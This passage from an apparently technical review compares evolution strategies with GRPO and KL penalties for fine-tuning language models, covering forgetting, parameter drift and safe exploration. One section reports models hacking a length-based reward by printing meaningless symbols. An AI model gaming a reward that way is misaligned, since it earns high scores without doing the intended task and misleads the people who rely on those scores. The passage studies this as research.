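The method saves memory because it doesn't use backpropagation and can regenerate the noise from stored random seeds. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies of networks with at most a few million parameters, so it is surprising that 30 copies are enough.

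In Runarsson and Yao's experiments, the best 30 candidates became the parents of the next generation, whereas the copies in this population are all discarded after each iteration. An infeasible copy could influence the next update but could not remain in the gap between two feasible regions. The experiments with these copies also had no constraints, so they don't test whether infeasible candidates can bridge such a gap.

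Qiu and colleagues tested whether an evolutionary method needs a KL penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. A model can hack this reward, meaning earn a high score in an unintended way, by printing a few meaningless symbols. The table gives averages from four runs per setting.

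| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | None |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.27 | None |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.81 | None |

Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without hacking and without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hack rarely keeps working after random changes to the parameters, so a method that rewards a whole neighborhood of models tends to avoid it. Another possible reason is that the altered copies of the model always chose their most probable token, so they could not produce a strange symbol through random sampling.

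The divergence figures are harder to interpret. The averages in the first two rows exclude the runs that hacked the reward, which makes those settings look better than they were. The standard deviations for GRPO ranged from 0.6 to 1.2, so the table doesn't show that a larger β increased the divergence. The GRPO runs at β = 0 that did not hack the reward ended about as far from the original model as the evolution strategies runs with the larger noise.

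Qiu and colleagues reported a large advantage for evolution strategies on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.3% of problems after training with evolution strategies and 14.8% with the better of two versions of GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same model on the same task and got 53.0% with evolution strategies and 56.4% with GRPO. Across the two models and four tasks they tested, GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement. Whatever the cause, the earlier GRPO result was far below what that model could reach.

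### Do evolution strategies make models forget?

Without a KL penalty, nothing explicitly protects what a model already knows. Abdi and colleagues took the model trained on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text. With evolution strategies, performance on Countdown stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

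Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row with evolution strategies and, for comparison, with GRPO at β = 0. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

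They explain the large parameter changes as a random walk. Most directions in a large model barely affect the reward, so the update in those directions is noise, which accumulates. The squared distance should be about α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of iterations and N the number of copies. With their settings, the formula gives about 87 for the distance after the first task, and the measured distance was 87.28. After four tasks the distance should double, and it reached 173.

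Changes in the parameters are therefore a poor measure of changes in behavior. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reset the many small parameter changes to zero, and most of the improvement remained. They also disputed that evolution strategies necessarily cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other tasks. The table shows the average change on those tasks, in percentage points, in how often the models succeeded on a single attempt and at least once in 32 attempts.

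| Model | Evolution strategies, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | Evolution strategies, 32 attempts | GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models lost little. GRPO was better on single attempts, while evolution strategies preserved more of the range of problems the models could solve at all.

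Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. This explanation fits the experiments by Abdi and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues, both of which used 200 training examples per task. But training with GRPO on the same 200 examples did not cause a loss of general knowledge, so a small training set cannot be the whole cause.

Training length also mattered in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues. Training for 300 iterations per task gave the best score on each task but badly damaged performance on earlier ones, while 100 iterations largely avoided this. Without the penalty, the developer no longer has to set β but still has to decide how far the model should move.

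### Violations during training

An evolutionary run can tolerate infeasible candidates because nobody builds them, but an agent may have to execute infeasible policies while it learns. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) warn that exploration can damage a robot or its surroundings, or injure people working nearby. They note that the Lagrangian method is safe if it converges to a feasible policy, but that it doesn't guarantee the safety of policies during training.

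Chow and colleagues instead start from a policy that meets the limit and divide the gap between its expected cost and the limit among the states. Each update may raise the expected cost in a state by no more than that state's share. Suppose the limit is 25, the current policy's discounted cost is 15 and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted steps add up to 100, so dividing the gap of 10 equally allows an increase of 0.1 per step. One version of the method corrects the policy's parameters after each update, and the other corrects each action. The guarantee that updated policies stay within the limit does not account for errors in the estimated costs. They tested the method on simulated robots and on a real one that navigated indoors.

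Zhang and colleagues also judge safety over all of training. They report that their controller reduced the violation rate by up to 74% and the size of violations by up to 89%. However, they deliberately allow violations early on, lowering the cost limit gradually so that the agent can explore.

Where the trials take place therefore matters more than whether the search produces a policy or a design. An evolutionary algorithm that tested its designs on real hardware would have the same problem. Training a language model is usually closer to training a robot in simulation than to training a real one, because harmful responses normally reach only the program that scores them.

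### Distance from a starting model

Constraint violation measures how far a solution is from being acceptable, whereas the KL penalty measures how far a policy is from its starting point. In the earlier example with a good and a bad response, a policy that chose the good one 90% of the time would have the same divergence, 0.37, as one that chose the bad one 90% of the time, so only the reward distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues, who compared nine ways of training on a learned reward, object that staying close to a reference can suppress valuable improvements for this reason.

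Several evolutionary methods therefore have no direct equivalent for β. If Deb's rules were applied to the KL divergence, they would always return the starting model, because only that model has zero divergence and would count as feasible. Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule lowers the penalty weight when the best candidates are feasible, but no level of divergence marks a policy as feasible. A developer can cap the divergence, but a policy within the cap may still be bad. If the reward error is heavy-tailed, a useless policy can score extremely well with even a tiny divergence.

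*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses both kinds of penalty in one objective. It maximizes helpfulness minus β times the KL divergence, subject to minimum scores for goals such as harmlessness. Each minimum is enforced by its own multiplier, so β can be set to preserve what the model learned before.

There is good evidence that limiting changes in a model's outputs can preserve its abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models forget when their predictions drift on the kind of text they first learned from. Regularizing on such text greatly reduced forgetting, and the model itself could generate the text. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters.

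Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, trained models to imitate examples while keeping each model close to a moving target, a blend of the current model and a frozen one. Ordinary training reduced earlier abilities by more than 53% on two tasks. Training with the moving target reduced them by less than 5% and improved performance on the new task nearly as much as ordinary training did.

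These results support controlling drift, but they don't show that the usual KL penalty is necessary or sufficient. Hoy and colleagues saw no loss of general knowledge with GRPO at β = 0. They cite work by Chen and colleagues suggesting that GRPO preserves abilities mainly because it learns from the model's own responses.

The usual penalty also measures drift only on the training prompts, so it misses shifts on other prompts. On Countdown, Hoy and colleagues found a smaller divergence with evolution strategies than with GRPO (0.21 compared with 0.38), in line with the results of Qiu and colleagues. But when they trained on mathematics, outputs on chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 with evolution strategies and by only 0.01 with GRPO.

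This weakens the case for the minimum penalty rule, which is to use the lowest weight that still enforces the constraint. A β of zero can look ideal on the training task even as the model loses abilities that neither the reward nor the penalty measures. A developer who wants to preserve those abilities has to choose β by testing the model on other tasks.
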